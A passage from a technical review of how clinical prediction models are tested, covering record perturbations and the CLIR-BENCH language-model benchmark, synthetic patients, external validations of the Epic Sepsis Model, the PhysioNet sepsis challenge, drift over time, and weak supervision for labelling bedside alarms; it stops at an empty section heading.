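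Held-out scores are also bad at revealing this fault, because so few patients have readings this extreme. Training does little to correct it for the same reason, since handling such rare patients well barely reduces a network's overall error. This fits Yao's conclusion, quoted by Axios, that "purely data-driven training alone is not sufficient". She recommends building medical knowledge into the models, and her group has also tried adding synthetic patients to the training data.

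### Changing the order, times and gaps in a record

Language models can now answer written questions about a patient's record, which lets testers check whether a model used the right readings. *CLIR-BENCH* (Nie, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,600 multiple-choice questions built from 500 intensive-care stays in MIMIC-IV. It links each question to the readings that determine its answer and to a rule for deriving that answer. A tester can therefore alter the rest of the record without changing the correct answer.

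Each question has four options, so guessing gives an accuracy of 25%. The best model, GPT-5.4 mini, reached 50.2%, and most of the others were close to guessing. Nie and colleagues then made five changes to the records:

- deleting readings that do not affect the answer;
- inserting long gaps that contain no relevant readings;
- removing all the timestamps;
- slightly changing the timestamps of irrelevant readings;
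- listing the readings in a random order, each with its correct timestamp.

Different changes damaged different tasks.

| Change | Task it damaged most clearly | Fall in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | Summarising the patient's overall course | 15.7 points |
| No timestamps | Finding one measurement at the moment another reached a set point, such as its lowest value | 6.6 points |
| Irrelevant readings deleted | Describing the trend in one measurement | 3.6 points |

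The shuffling result is the most informative because every reading keeps its time, so a shuffled record contains the same information as the original. A model that loses accuracy must have been relying on the order of the lines. Qwen3.6-27B, the language model most sensitive to these changes, lost 5.5 points across all tasks when the order was random, 3.2 without timestamps and 2.0 when the irrelevant timestamps changed.

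The other two results in the table are hard to interpret because the models in this experiment were barely better than guessing even on the original records, with overall accuracies of 23.6% to 26.6%. On the task that suffered most from missing timestamps, none of them exceeded 27.5%. Qwen3.6-27B's score on summaries did have room to fall, at 74.0%. GPT-5.4 mini would have suited the timestamp test better, since it answered 63.3% of those questions correctly on the original records.

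The smaller Qwen3.5 models and two adapted forecasting models sometimes became more accurate when Nie and colleagues deleted irrelevant readings or inserted gaps. Some changes also raised accuracy on the tasks of predicting the range of the next reading and choosing the next treatment. Nie and colleagues attribute these gains to "shortcut relief" and do not count them as robustness. The original record already contained the readings that determine the answer, so a model that used them properly would not have improved. The change probably removed something that had been distracting or misleading the model.

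This rule is sensible for any test where the change should make no difference, because an improvement is then as much a sign as a decline that the model depends on something irrelevant. Some of the gains may also be due to chance, since these models perform close to the level of guessing.

Average accuracy can also hide a lot of instability. When Nie and colleagues deleted only irrelevant readings, the forecasting models changed their answers in 54.6% of examples and switched between right and wrong in 28.5%, although their average accuracy changed little. Random guessing would produce rates of 75% and 37.5%. The forecasting models were much closer to those rates than to zero, the rate expected of a model that used only the relevant readings. Qwen3.6-27B changed 32.2% of its answers.

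Nie and colleagues also edited the decisive readings so that the correct answer changed. In every group of models, fewer than 1.2% of answers changed accordingly. This supports their conclusion that the models do not base their answers on the patient's own readings, but the figure is puzzlingly low. Random guessing would give the right answer both before and after the edit in about 6% of cases (¼ × ¼). Such a low rate suggests that the models repeat the same answers regardless of the edit, yet their answers often changed after irrelevant edits. The way the benchmark counts a change may explain part of this discrepancy.

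### Patients who could not exist

The main objection to all these tests is that a constructed patient may be medically impossible, because measurements in a living body change together. If a tester raises a patient's heart rate to 180 and leaves the blood pressure, breathing and blood tests as they were, those other values still describe a stable patient. A small change in the model's output may then be reasonable, or the model may be failing because its training data contained no such combination. That failure would occur with real patients only if they could have the combination.

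Fabricated records can also be unrealistic in ways that a doctor checking the values would miss. *ICare-DT* (2026) describes a generator that keeps real intensive-care records and adds simulated treatment responses to 12 of the measurements. The developers tested it by training a simple classifier to distinguish generated records from real ones, using 644 summary figures per patient. For an early version of the generator, the classifier separated the two almost perfectly (AUROC 0.9999).

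The generator's main fault was the timing of its measurements. Laboratories measure creatinine only occasionally, so in hourly records of real patients, the value was the same as the previous hour's in 97% of hours. The generator wrote a new value every hour, so even if each value was plausible, no hospital would record such a sequence. A later version still had an AUROC of 0.963 before further corrections, and the generator passed the check only once it reproduced the measurement process.

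Testers could run the same check on any set of constructed patients. It would be especially useful for critically ill patients made by editing a few vital signs, because a model might react to an unnatural pattern of recording instead of the illness. A classifier can only detect differences that its summary figures capture, so a set could pass and still contain impossible patients. The check also needs care when the condition is rare, because a realistic record of an unusual illness should differ from the average patient's.

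D'Amour and colleagues avoided most of this problem because they only moved or deleted real values. Their edited records are still unusual. A hospital might take its routine blood samples in the evening, but moving an entire admission also moves meals, sleep and ward rounds. D'Amour and colleagues acknowledge that the time of day and the choice of tests are not purely operational. Kidney function varies over the day, and the deleted tests contain information about the patient's health, so a good model could justifiably change its prediction a little.

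They therefore treat the edits as an approximation. The objection does not undermine their main conclusion, which is based on the differences between the networks. Networks that respond to an edited record by very different amounts cannot all be right, whatever the correct response is, and the held-out score did not show which to trust.

Unedited records can also contain implausible values. In one of *CLIR-BENCH*'s published example questions, the correct summary describes lactate falling from 532 to 3.4. Blood lactate is normally below about 2 millimoles per litre, and no patient could survive a value of 532 in that unit. The number may belong to a different test with a similar name. The question passed both automatic filters and human review, so it would be worth checking ordinary test sets for impossible values too.

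### Rare patients and uncertain labels

A constructed patient may be possible but so rare that a model's errors on it would seldom matter. Rarity can also be the best reason to construct one, because a hospital cannot wait for a disaster to learn how its models behave in one. *Generating synthetic electronic health record data using agent-based models* (2026) simulates an emergency department during a mass casualty incident, when many injured people arrive at once. An agent-based model moves simulated individuals, such as patients, through the department according to set rules, and their interactions produce crowding and delays.

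The study first simulated normal conditions and compared the simulated patients' lengths of stay with real ones in MIMIC-IV. It also compared how models trained on real records performed on real and simulated test patients. After these checks, it simulated the incident and counted how many stays of more than four hours the models missed per 100 patients.

Checking the simulator against normal days before using it for a disaster is good practice, and the tests of critical patients would benefit from a similar step. But a simulator that reproduces normal days well can still be wrong about a disaster, when staff may abandon the usual rules. A poor result on a simulated disaster is therefore best treated as a reason to investigate the model, and a good result does not guarantee that the model would perform well in a real one.

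Labelling a constructed patient correctly also often requires judgement. Pias and colleagues relied on doctors, while *DeVisE* (2025), a study of medical language models, takes its severity ranges from clinical guidelines. It divides heart rate into five bands: 1–40, 41–50, 51–90, 91–110 and 111–200 beats per minute. Testers can change a real intensive-care patient's recorded heart rate from one band to another and see whether the predicted risk of death or length of stay changes.

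Published ranges are easier to defend than one team's opinion, and other researchers can repeat the test. But the ranges are broad: the lowest band includes heart rates that hardly any conscious patient could have, and the highest includes rates seen in both a mild fever and a life-threatening rhythm. Guideline bands also reflect how worrying a sign is rather than how likely the patient is to die. Of the patients in the group that *DeVisE* uses, 7% died in hospital.

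Testers can rely less on judgement by checking only whether the predicted risk moves in the right direction. If a heart rate moves from a normal band to a dangerous one and everything else stays the same, the predicted risk should usually rise. This test needs no exact risk or yes-or-no label for the edited patient. It would catch a model whose prediction does not change at all, the most serious fault that Pias and colleagues describe, but it could not show whether the prediction changes enough.

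A generative model can also predict what would happen to the edited patient. Akagi, Seki and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Counterfactual Patient Timelines from Real-World Data*, trained one on the records of more than 300,000 patients. They took patients admitted with COVID-19 in 2023, changed their age, creatinine or C-reactive protein (a marker of inflammation), and simulated the next seven days. Simulated deaths were more common at older ages and at higher values of either blood test, as doctors would expect.

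This method can give a probability instead of the verdict a doctor would give, and it can let the patient's later measurements change along with the edited one. However, Akagi and colleagues' check confirms only that the risks move in the right direction, and a tester would need more evidence than that to use them as labels. The generator also learned from hospital records, so if those records contain few patients with extreme readings, it may misjudge the same patients as the model it is meant to test.

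Nie and colleagues took the most cautious approach, editing decisive readings only in questions where a fixed rule could produce the new answer, such as which measurement changed first. They left out forecasting and treatment decisions because they could not yet generate reliable new labels for them. A rule can recalculate a trend from edited readings, but it cannot determine whether an edited patient would have deteriorated the next day, which is the kind of prediction hospitals most want to test.

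## Sepsis and intensive-care models moved to other hospitals and later years

Testing a model on real patients at other hospitals avoids a problem with synthetic perturbations, which can produce patient records that could not occur. Sepsis models have had more of this testing than most. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hundreds of American hospitals run software meant to predict sepsis.

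### The Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine

The most studied of these programs is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital records software company Epic Systems. Its first version is a logistic regression that updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes. Healthcare Innovation reported that Epic built it using data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015.

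*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Its definition of sepsis combined two sets of criteria: the surveillance definition of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and a billing code accompanied by two signs of inflammation and one of organ failure within six hours.

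Epic's sepsis prediction model had an AUROC of 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The table shows alerts at a score of 6 or higher, calculated from the published totals.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
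| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model raised an alert in 18% of all stays but missed 67% of those with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. Most of the patients with sepsis that it flagged received timely antibiotics anyway. Only 183 did not, which is one for every 38 alerts.

Epic disputed the study in a statement that Jercich quoted in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company argued that the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital would do first. A higher threshold would have reduced the false alarms, but it could not have caught more cases or changed the AUROC. Epic also counted the 183 patients as a benefit, because staff might otherwise have missed them. That is reasonable, but a hospital would have to weigh that benefit against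 the other 6,788 alerts.

The two sides also defined sepsis differently. In University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the study's authors accepted that Epic's analysis was not wrong but objected that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes alone. He said the two sides also differed over its onset and timing.

The timing of a prediction matters because the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who orders antibiotics already suspects an infection, so a model can score well by repeating the doctor's suspicion. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Kamran and colleagues that checked for this. The model's AUROC was 0.62 overall but 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when they counted only predictions made before treatment began.

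Later validations of the first version gave mixed results. A study of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals found that the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, according to University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A meta-analysis covered by TechTarget put its average AUROC at 0.65. Dutta and colleagues note that one of the best results, an AUROC of 0.83, came from a study that identified sepsis by diagnosis codes. This fits the argument about definitions, although that study was also done at a different hospital.

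### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It combines many decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own records. Epic also adopted the international consensus definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, as Becker's Hospital Review reported in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*. Sepsis-3 requires a suspected infection and a rise of at least two points in an organ-failure score. In practice, researchers identify suspected infection from orders for antibiotics and cultures (laboratory tests for bacteria).

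*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four health systems. Each health system had tuned the updated model on its own past patients.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis rate | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
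| Precision at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30.1% | 15.4% | 9.8% | 20.0% |

The original model, running silently on the same patients, had AUROCs between 0.65 and 0.84, and the new model did better at every site. Epic had estimated 0.83 to 0.86 for the new model, so the gap between the developer's figures and outside results has largely closed. Performance still varies between hospitals, even with one definition of sepsis and local tuning. The thresholds vary too. If Michigan had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its cases, and probably far fewer.

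The last row of the table is a reason for caution. Epic advises hospitals to ignore the model's scores in a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores are unreliable. Wong, Currey and colleagues therefore excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. These patients made up almost a third of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and the model could give no usable warning for any of them.

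A hospital that hasn't tuned the model may still get a similar AUROC. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) ran the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston and got an AUROC of 0.86. Neither they nor Wong, Currey and colleagues ran tuned and untuned versions on the same patients, so the benefit of tuning is unknown.

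Tuttle and colleagues argue that such figures overstate performance. The usual method keeps one score per stay. They used the highest score in the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and the highest score in the whole stay for everyone else. Stays without sepsis had a median length of 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for stays with sepsis, so most patients without sepsis had little time to trigger a false alarm.

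They then scored each hourly prediction on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The average AUROC fell to 0.62, and precision fell from 14.5% to 4%, which means 24 false alerts for each correct one. When they also simulated many hospitals' practice of muting alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUROC was 0.53.

Other studies of individual predictions found much smaller drops. Dutta and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.84 for sepsis within eight hours, using a locally trained version. Part of the difference probably comes from how the AUROC was calculated. Tuttle and colleagues calculated it separately for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so they only compared patients at the same point in their stay. Pooling all hours also rewards a model for scoring new arrivals higher than patients who have been in hospital for days, because most sepsis begins early.

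### Why AUROC can fall at a new hospital

A lower AUROC at a new hospital may not be due to a fault in the model. Suppose a model sorts 1,000 patients into low-, medium- and high-risk groups, in which 1%, 10% and 40% of patients develop sepsis. The AUROC is 0.87 if pairs of patients with the same score count as half.

The table shows this hospital and three hypothetical changes. Each cell gives the number of sepsis cases among the patients with that score.

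| | Low | Medium | High | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original hospital | 7 of 700 | 20 of 200 | 40 of 100 | 0.87 |
| Sicker patients | 1 of 100 | 50 of 500 | 160 of 400 | 0.74 |
| Late blood tests | 27 of 750 | 20 of 200 | 20 of 50 | 0.71 |
| Broader definition | 37 of 700 | 20 of 200 | 40 of 100 | 0.71 |

In the second row, only the case mix changes, meaning the kinds of patients who come to the hospital. The model is as accurate about each patient as before, because the three risks are still 1%, 10% and 40%. But the new hospital has few of the obviously healthy patients who are easy to rank below a patient with sepsis, so AUROC falls by 0.13.

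In the third row, measurement practice changes. Blood results arrive too late for half of the high-risk patients, so the software fills in a normal value and those 50 patients get a low score. In the fourth row, the patients and scores are the same as at the original hospital, but another 30 low-risk patients count as having sepsis under a broader definition.

AUROC alone cannot distinguish these causes. The frequency of sepsis at each score helps, because it stays the same when only the case mix changes. In the other two rows, sepsis among patients with low scores rises from 1% to 3.6% in one and 5.3% in the other. To separate those two causes, a tester can label the same patients under both definitions, or compare patients whose blood results arrived on time with the rest. The remedies also differ, because a hospital can fix the handling of late results, but retraining would not reverse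 a drop in AUROC caused by the loss of easy-to-classify patients.

Effects as large as those in the example also occur in real data. Dutta and colleagues trained the revised Epic model on earlier patients from one Massachusetts hospital system, then ran it silently on 198,494 encounters at nine hospitals in that system. The AUROC was 0.89 overall and 0.75 among patients admitted through the emergency department. The main difference between the two groups is that 68% of all encounters were emergency visits by people who went home, hardly any of whom had sepsis.

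Age has a similar effect. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, the AUROC was 0.86 overall but 0.75 for patients over 69. Individual measurements can also be more useful in some wards than in others. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* reports that 95.1% of clinical variables had a statistically significant association with sepsis in one hospital's emergency department, compared with 37.7% in its intensive-care unit. Significance also depends on the number of patients, so these percentages may exaggerate the difference.

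The two Michigan studies are risky to compare directly because their case mix differed. The 2021 study covered admitted patients, while the 2026 study also included people who only visited the emergency department. If these extra patients were easy to classify, the rise from 0.63 to 0.82 overstates the improvement. The 2026 comparison of both versions on the same patients is much stronger evidence that the new model is better.

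Dutta and colleagues also measured the effect of the sepsis definition by scoring the same predictions for the same patients against three definitions. One, SEP-1, is a federal hospital quality measure based on signs of inflammation and organ failure. Another, the Adult Sepsis Event, is the CDC's surveillance definition and requires longer antibiotic treatment.

| Definition | Share of encounters | AUROC | AUPRC |
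|---|---|---|---|
| SEP-1 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 0.16 |
| Sepsis-3 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 2.0% | 0.85 | 0.11 |

Changing only the sepsis definition changed the AUROC by 0.09, nearly as much as the full range across the four health systems that Wong, Currey and colleagues studied. The model had its highest AUPRC on Sepsis-3, the definition used in its training, but its highest AUROC on SEP-1.

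Differences in definitions and case mix could therefore account for much of the original gap of 0.13 to 0.20 between Epic's and Michigan's figures. They cannot explain all of it, because Kamran and colleagues' result points to a real fault in the model. No published analysis estimates how much each cause contributes.

### Eighty-eight models and an unseen hospital

The 2019 PhysioNet challenge, described in *Early Prediction of Sepsis From Clinical Data* (Reyna, Josef and colleagues, 2020), tested many sepsis models. The competing teams received 40,336 intensive-care records from Beth Israel Deaconess in Boston (system A), the source of the MIMIC data, and Emory in Atlanta (system B). The hidden test records came from both of these hospital systems and a third, system C, from which the teams had no data.

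Every hour, each model had to decide whether to predict sepsis. The organisers rewarded correct predictions from 12 hours before onset to 3 hours after it, with the highest reward at 6 hours before. They penalised missed cases heavily and false alarms lightly, then rescaled the total:

score = (U − U₀) / (U* − U₀)

U is the model's total, U* is the highest possible total, and U₀ is the total for a program that never predicts sepsis. A perfect model scores 1, and a model with a negative score is worse than no model. Reyna and Clifford (2020), in *Voting of predictive models for clinical outcomes*, list the results by hospital system. These are the five winning teams:

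| Final rank | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.433 | 0.434 | −0.123 |
| 2 | 0.409 | 0.396 | −0.042 |
| 3 | 0.422 | 0.395 | −0.146 |
| 4 | 0.420 | 0.401 | −0.156 |
| 5 | 0.401 | 0.407 | −0.094 |

At the unseen hospital system, all five entries did worse than a model that never raises an alarm. Whether the ranking of the entries held depends on the metric. The next table gives rank correlations between systems.

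| | A and B | A and C | B and C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge score | 0.949 | −0.033 | 0.013 |
| AUROC | 0.973 | 0.938 | 0.947 |

The models ranked almost identically at A and C by AUROC, which measures how well a model orders patients by risk. But by the challenge score, a model's rank at A did not predict its rank at C. The most likely explanation is that the models' alarm thresholds did not transfer. Each team chose its threshold using data from A and B, and such a threshold can produce far too many or too few alarms where risk scores run higher or lower. Models with thresholds set on hospital ECG recordings had the same problem with recordings from handheld devices.

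The rank correlation can be high even if every model's AUROC has fallen. Reyna and colleagues also report that entries overfitted to the shared data typically did worse on the hidden system, particularly if they encoded one hospital's data-collection habits. D'Amour and colleagues exposed the same weakness in their kidney-injury networks by moving and deleting blood tests.

The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so agreement between them was not evidence that they were right. Reyna and Clifford found that the models' predictions were especially similar at C, where the best models agreed closely about most patients. A combined vote still outperformed the individual models, especially at C.

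### What changes over time

Epic's original training data ended in 2015 and the Michigan test began in 2018, so the test data differed from the training data in both time and place. The model may also have worsened over time. According to Mayo Clinic Platform's *Early Recognition of Sepsis Looks Much More Doable Now* (2022), an analysis by the news outlet STAT found that its predictive value had dropped significantly. Dutta and colleagues detected no drift in the revised model, but they followed it for less than six months.

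The main public databases each suit one kind of test. eICU covers many American hospitals but only 2014 and 2015, so it is better for studying differences between hospitals. Zhang and colleagues, for example, moved a mortality model to a new region with no visible loss of performance. MIMIC-IV covers more than a decade at one hospital, but its curators shifted all dates to protect privacy and give only a three-year window for each patient's real dates. Researchers can therefore compare periods but cannot date a sudden change precisely.

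Brajer, Cozzi and colleagues (2020), in *Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model*, trained a model to predict death during a hospital stay, using admissions to one Duke University hospital in 2014 and 2015. Its performance barely declined on later admissions and at other hospitals.

| Test | Deaths | AUROC | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same hospital, 2014–2015 | 3.0% | 0.87 | 0.29 |
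| Same hospital, 2018 | 2.7% | 0.85 | 0.17 |
| Second hospital, 2018 | 1.8% | 0.89 | 0.22 |
| Third hospital, 2018 | 2.1% | 0.84 | 0.13 |
| Same hospital, 2019 | 1.6% | 0.86 | 0.14 |

The first death rate is for the whole 2014–2015 dataset, but the test used a quarter of it. It may have helped that death has one definition everywhere and that all three hospitals belong to the same health system.

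Precision fell from 12% in the first test to 8.5% in the last, with sensitivity held at 60%. A lower death rate can explain this drop. In the first test, the model produced 1.5 correct alerts and 10.4 false ones per 100 admissions, which implies about 2.5 deaths. If only 1.6 patients per 100 died and the model were unchanged, it would produce about 1.0 correct alert and 10.5 false ones, and precision would be 8.5%. Staff would see more false alarms for each correct one, even though the model was no worse at recognising patients at risk.

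Predicting suicide risk is a harder test because the records changed over time. Xiong, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer*, predicted suicide attempts within a year among mental-health patients at Mass General Brigham in Boston, mainly using counts of diagnoses, drugs, procedures and tests from the previous year. The study period included the 2015 US switch to new diagnosis codes and the COVID-19 pandemic.

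ADAPT fits a separate regression to each year's data. It treats mixtures of these yearly models as possible futures and discards any that do badly on current patients. Finally, it chooses the model with the smallest loss in the worst remaining future. ADAPT is "adversarial" only in that it optimizes for the worst case, and it does not alter patient records.

They measured ageing by comparing an old model with a new one on the same year's patients:

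loss = (AUROC_new − AUROC_old) / (AUROC_new − 0.5)

If a new model has an AUROC of 0.80, a 10% loss means the old one has 0.77. The table compares ADAPT with four other methods. Two are regressions, one fitted to all years to date (pooled) and one to the latest year only. The others are TransGLM, which draws on data from similar past years, and maximin, which aims to perform as well as possible in the worst past year.

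| Method | AUROC in training year | Loss after 2 years | Loss after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAPT | 0.815 | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Pooled | 0.800 | 5.1% | 12.1% |
| TransGLM | 0.794 | 6.5% | 18.0% |
| Latest year only | 0.763 | not given | over 17% |
| Maximin | 0.730 | 3.5% | 5.2% |

Maximin's performance fell the least over eight years, mostly because it was low to begin with. Effective robustness corrects for this problem in image classifiers.

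Even the large losses are moderate in absolute terms. For a model that starts at 0.80, an 18% loss is a drop of 0.05. A change of hospital may matter more. On patients from 2020, ADAPT models from earlier years averaged 0.881 in Boston, where even the oldest stayed above 0.86, but only 0.800 at Duke. Duke's patients may be harder to rank, but we can't tell without a model trained there.

Some kinds of model may also lose accuracy over time faster than others. In *Drift Happens*, Holzinger and Colletti (2026) trained models on all data up to a given date and tested them on every earlier and later period. The models that relied on localised, highly distinctive features were the most accurate at first but deteriorated fastest. Large pretrained models, with only a final layer trained on the task, were less accurate at first and declined more gradually. The data were 37,921 American yearbook portraits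 from 1905 to 2013, online product reviews, and the titles and abstracts of scientific papers. Hairstyles and vocabulary change for different reasons than hospital records do, so the finding is only a hypothesis for clinical models. The same scheme of training and test periods would work well on hospital records.

### What a perturbation test could have revealed

A perturbation test could probably have exposed the original Epic model's dependence on treatment. A tester would delete antibiotic orders from the records of patients with sepsis, leave their vital signs and blood tests unchanged, and measure how far the scores fall. No published study found so far has done this. Kamran and colleagues reached a similar result with unedited records by using only predictions made before treatment.

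Changes in measurement practice are also easy to simulate. A tester could delay or remove early blood counts and record how the scores change. Epic's own validation of the revised model came close to this. It found that scores in the first hour were highly variable when the blood count was missing, which led to the advice to ignore those scores. The variable thresholds at the four health systems are harder to predict, because they depend on the whole patient population and not only on how one record is handled.

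To measure the effects of case mix or a new outcome definition, a tester has to choose different patients or different labels, because altering records cannot reveal these effects. The tester can do both before a model leaves its first hospital by calculating the AUROC separately for admitted patients, older patients and each ward, and under each common definition. Dutta and colleagues' results show how informative this can be.

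Xiong and colleagues provide a rare comparison of simulated and real drift. They simulated 15 periods of data in which the relation between inputs and outcome changed gradually, with one sudden break. When current data were scarce, ADAPT did best on later periods, TransGLM came second, and maximin was usually last. These three methods took the same places in the real test on 2020 patients in Boston. This agreement is encouraging, but the comparison covers only five methods, and the same team designed both the simulation and ADAPT.

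The PhysioNet entries would allow a much larger check. The organisers have the code, the hidden records and the scores for each hospital system. They could perturb the records from A, for example by deleting tests or changing their timing, and see whether the entries that change least do best at C. Reyna and Clifford were able to use 70 entries in their own analysis, enough to distinguish a rank correlation above about 0.24 from zero. The perturbations could add little for AUROC, because a model's rank at A already predicts its rank at C almost perfectly. Even a modest correlation would be useful for the challenge score, since unperturbed results from A don't predict results at C. No published study found so far has tried this.

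## Hospital alarms: estimating a classifier's accuracy from weak labels

A hospital that wants to test a model on its own patients needs correct labels, but it usually has none for bedside alarms. For example, a hospital considering software that has worked well elsewhere at silencing needless alarms might have thousands of its own alarms on file but no record of which ones needed a response. Weak supervision, also called data programming, estimates the missing labels by combining the output of many imperfect rules. Pugh and colleagues (2022) used it to predict how an alarm classifier would score in a study with manual labels.

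### The Philadelphia alarms and what it cost to label them

Researchers at the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia filmed 551 hours of care for 100 children on a medical ward in 2014 and 2015. *Acceptability, Feasibility, and Cost of Using Video to Evaluate Alarm Fatigue* (MacMurchy, Stemler and colleagues, 2017) describes how a reviewer watched the video for each alarm and judged whether the alarm was valid, meaning correct about the patient's state, and whether it was actionable, meaning that staff intervened or should have. A research coordinator and a physician separately judged 883 alarms and agreed on validity for 99.3% of them and on actionability for 99.7%.

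These judgements took an average of 54 seconds per alarm, plus 132 seconds of the physician's time for nearly half the alarms. The whole study cost $171,550, including $27,588 for video review. Most of the rest went on recruiting families, filming, supervision and equipment. Rules that use only the data stored by the monitors would avoid almost all of this cost.

The recordings contain 9,547 clinical alarms, which concern the patient and not the equipment. Pugh and colleagues used five of the 26 types.

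| Alarm | Alarms | Suppressible | Readings during alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low blood oxygen | 3,265 | 81% | 11,300 |
| Low breathing rate | 312 | 35% | 527 |
| High breathing rate | 574 | 25% | 968 |
| Low heart rate | 79 | 38% | 145 |
| High heart rate | 1,315 | 3% | 6,081 |

Pugh and colleagues define an alarm as suppressible unless it is both valid and actionable, but their labels seem to record something narrower. The percentages in the table imply that about 54% of the alarms were suppressible, the same figure they give for invalid alarms. The suppressible share should be higher, because it should also include valid alarms that needed no action. An earlier pilot at the same hospital found many of these. In *Association Between Exposure to Nonactionable Physiologic Monitor Alarms and Response Time*, Bonafide, Lin and colleagues reported that 24.4% of oxygen alarms on the ward were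 valid but only 1.9% were actionable. The 2022 study therefore probably tests whether a classifier recognises false alarms, not whether it recognises alarms that staff can ignore.

The classifiers are simple. The one for low-oxygen alarms silences an alarm if the oxygen reading is above a set threshold. Its sensitivity is the share of suppressible alarms that it silences, and its specificity, which matters most for safety, is the share of other alarms that still sound.

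### From two interviews to 62 labelling functions

In two one-hour interviews, two paediatricians gave Pugh and colleagues 18 guidelines for judging an alarm. Six required information that the dataset lacked. The team turned the other 12 into labelling functions, each of which either labels an alarm or abstains. Two of them amount to these rules:

- If the alarm lasted at least 60 seconds, label it non-suppressible. Otherwise, abstain.
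- If the heart rates from the ECG and the oxygen sensor differ by more than 20 beats per minute, label the alarm suppressible. Otherwise, abstain.

A long alarm suggests real trouble, while two sensors that disagree about the same heart suggest a technical fault.

Most guidelines became several functions with different settings. The long-alarm rule has versions for 60, 65 and 70 seconds, and each of three guidelines about anomalies in a vital-sign trace has 11 versions. In total there are 62 functions, of which 40 can only label an alarm suppressible and 22 can only label it non-suppressible.

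The simplest way to combine the functions' labels is a majority vote. The alarm gets the label that most of the non-abstaining functions give, and the confidence is the share of them that give it. Suppose an alarm lasts 75 seconds and its oxygen trace contains a large spike. All three long-alarm functions label it non-suppressible, and all 11 oxygen-trace functions label it suppressible. The majority vote is suppressible, with a confidence of 79% (11/14). But these 14 functions represent only two guidelines, and the vote favors the oxygen-trace guideline because the team wrote more versions of it.

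### How Snorkel estimates accuracy without correct labels

Snorkel, a widely used program for weak supervision, gives more weight to the labeling functions it estimates to be more accurate. *Interactive Weak Supervision* (2020) defines a function's accuracy α as the probability that its label is correct when it does not abstain. Snorkel has no correct labels to compare against, so it estimates accuracy from how often the functions agree with each other.

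Three functions are enough to show how this works. Suppose that they never abstain, that each is equally accurate for both classes, and that their errors are independent once the true label is known. Let a = 2α − 1, so a is 0 for a function that guesses and 1 for one that is always right. Then the share of alarms on which functions i and j agree is:

agreement = (1 + aᵢaⱼ) / 2

Suppose functions 1 and 2 agree on 74% of alarms, 1 and 3 on 66%, and 2 and 3 on 62%. Then a₁a₂ is 0.48, a₁a₃ is 0.32 and a₂a₃ is 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third leaves only function 1:

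a₁² = 0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64

So a₁ is 0.8, and function 1 is 90% accurate. The other two products then give accuracies of 80% and 70% for the other two functions. The square root could also be −0.8, which would make all three functions worse than guessing. *Universalizing Weak Supervision* (2021) points out that knowing the sign of one accuracy is enough to recover the rest. This is one reason to ask doctors only for guidelines they believe are better than chance, as Pugh and colleagues did.

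Each function's accuracy determines how much its label counts. Suppose function 1 labels an alarm suppressible and the other two label it non-suppressible. Function 1 contributes odds of 9 to 1 in favour of suppressible (0.9/0.1), and the other two together contribute odds of 9.3 to 1 against (0.8/0.2 × 0.7/0.3). The assumed class balance, called the prior, can then decide the label. If the two classes are equally common, the alarm is labelled non-suppressible with 51% confidence. If 80% of all alarms are suppressible, the odds start at 4 to 1 in favour, and the alarm is labelled suppressible with 79% confidence.

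Real functions also abstain, so Snorkel fits a fuller model to all of them at once. Dey, Goswami and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Classification of Vital Sign Alerts as Real or Artifact*, write it in this form:

p(outputs, true labels) ∝ exp( Σ [ θⱼ · correctᵢⱼ + φⱼ · activeᵢⱼ ] )

The sum runs over every alarm i and function j. The term "correct" is 1 if the function gave the true label and 0 otherwise, and "active" is 1 if the function did not abstain. Snorkel finds the weights θ and φ that make the observed outputs most likely, averaging over the unknown true labels.

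### Why several versions of one rule cause trouble

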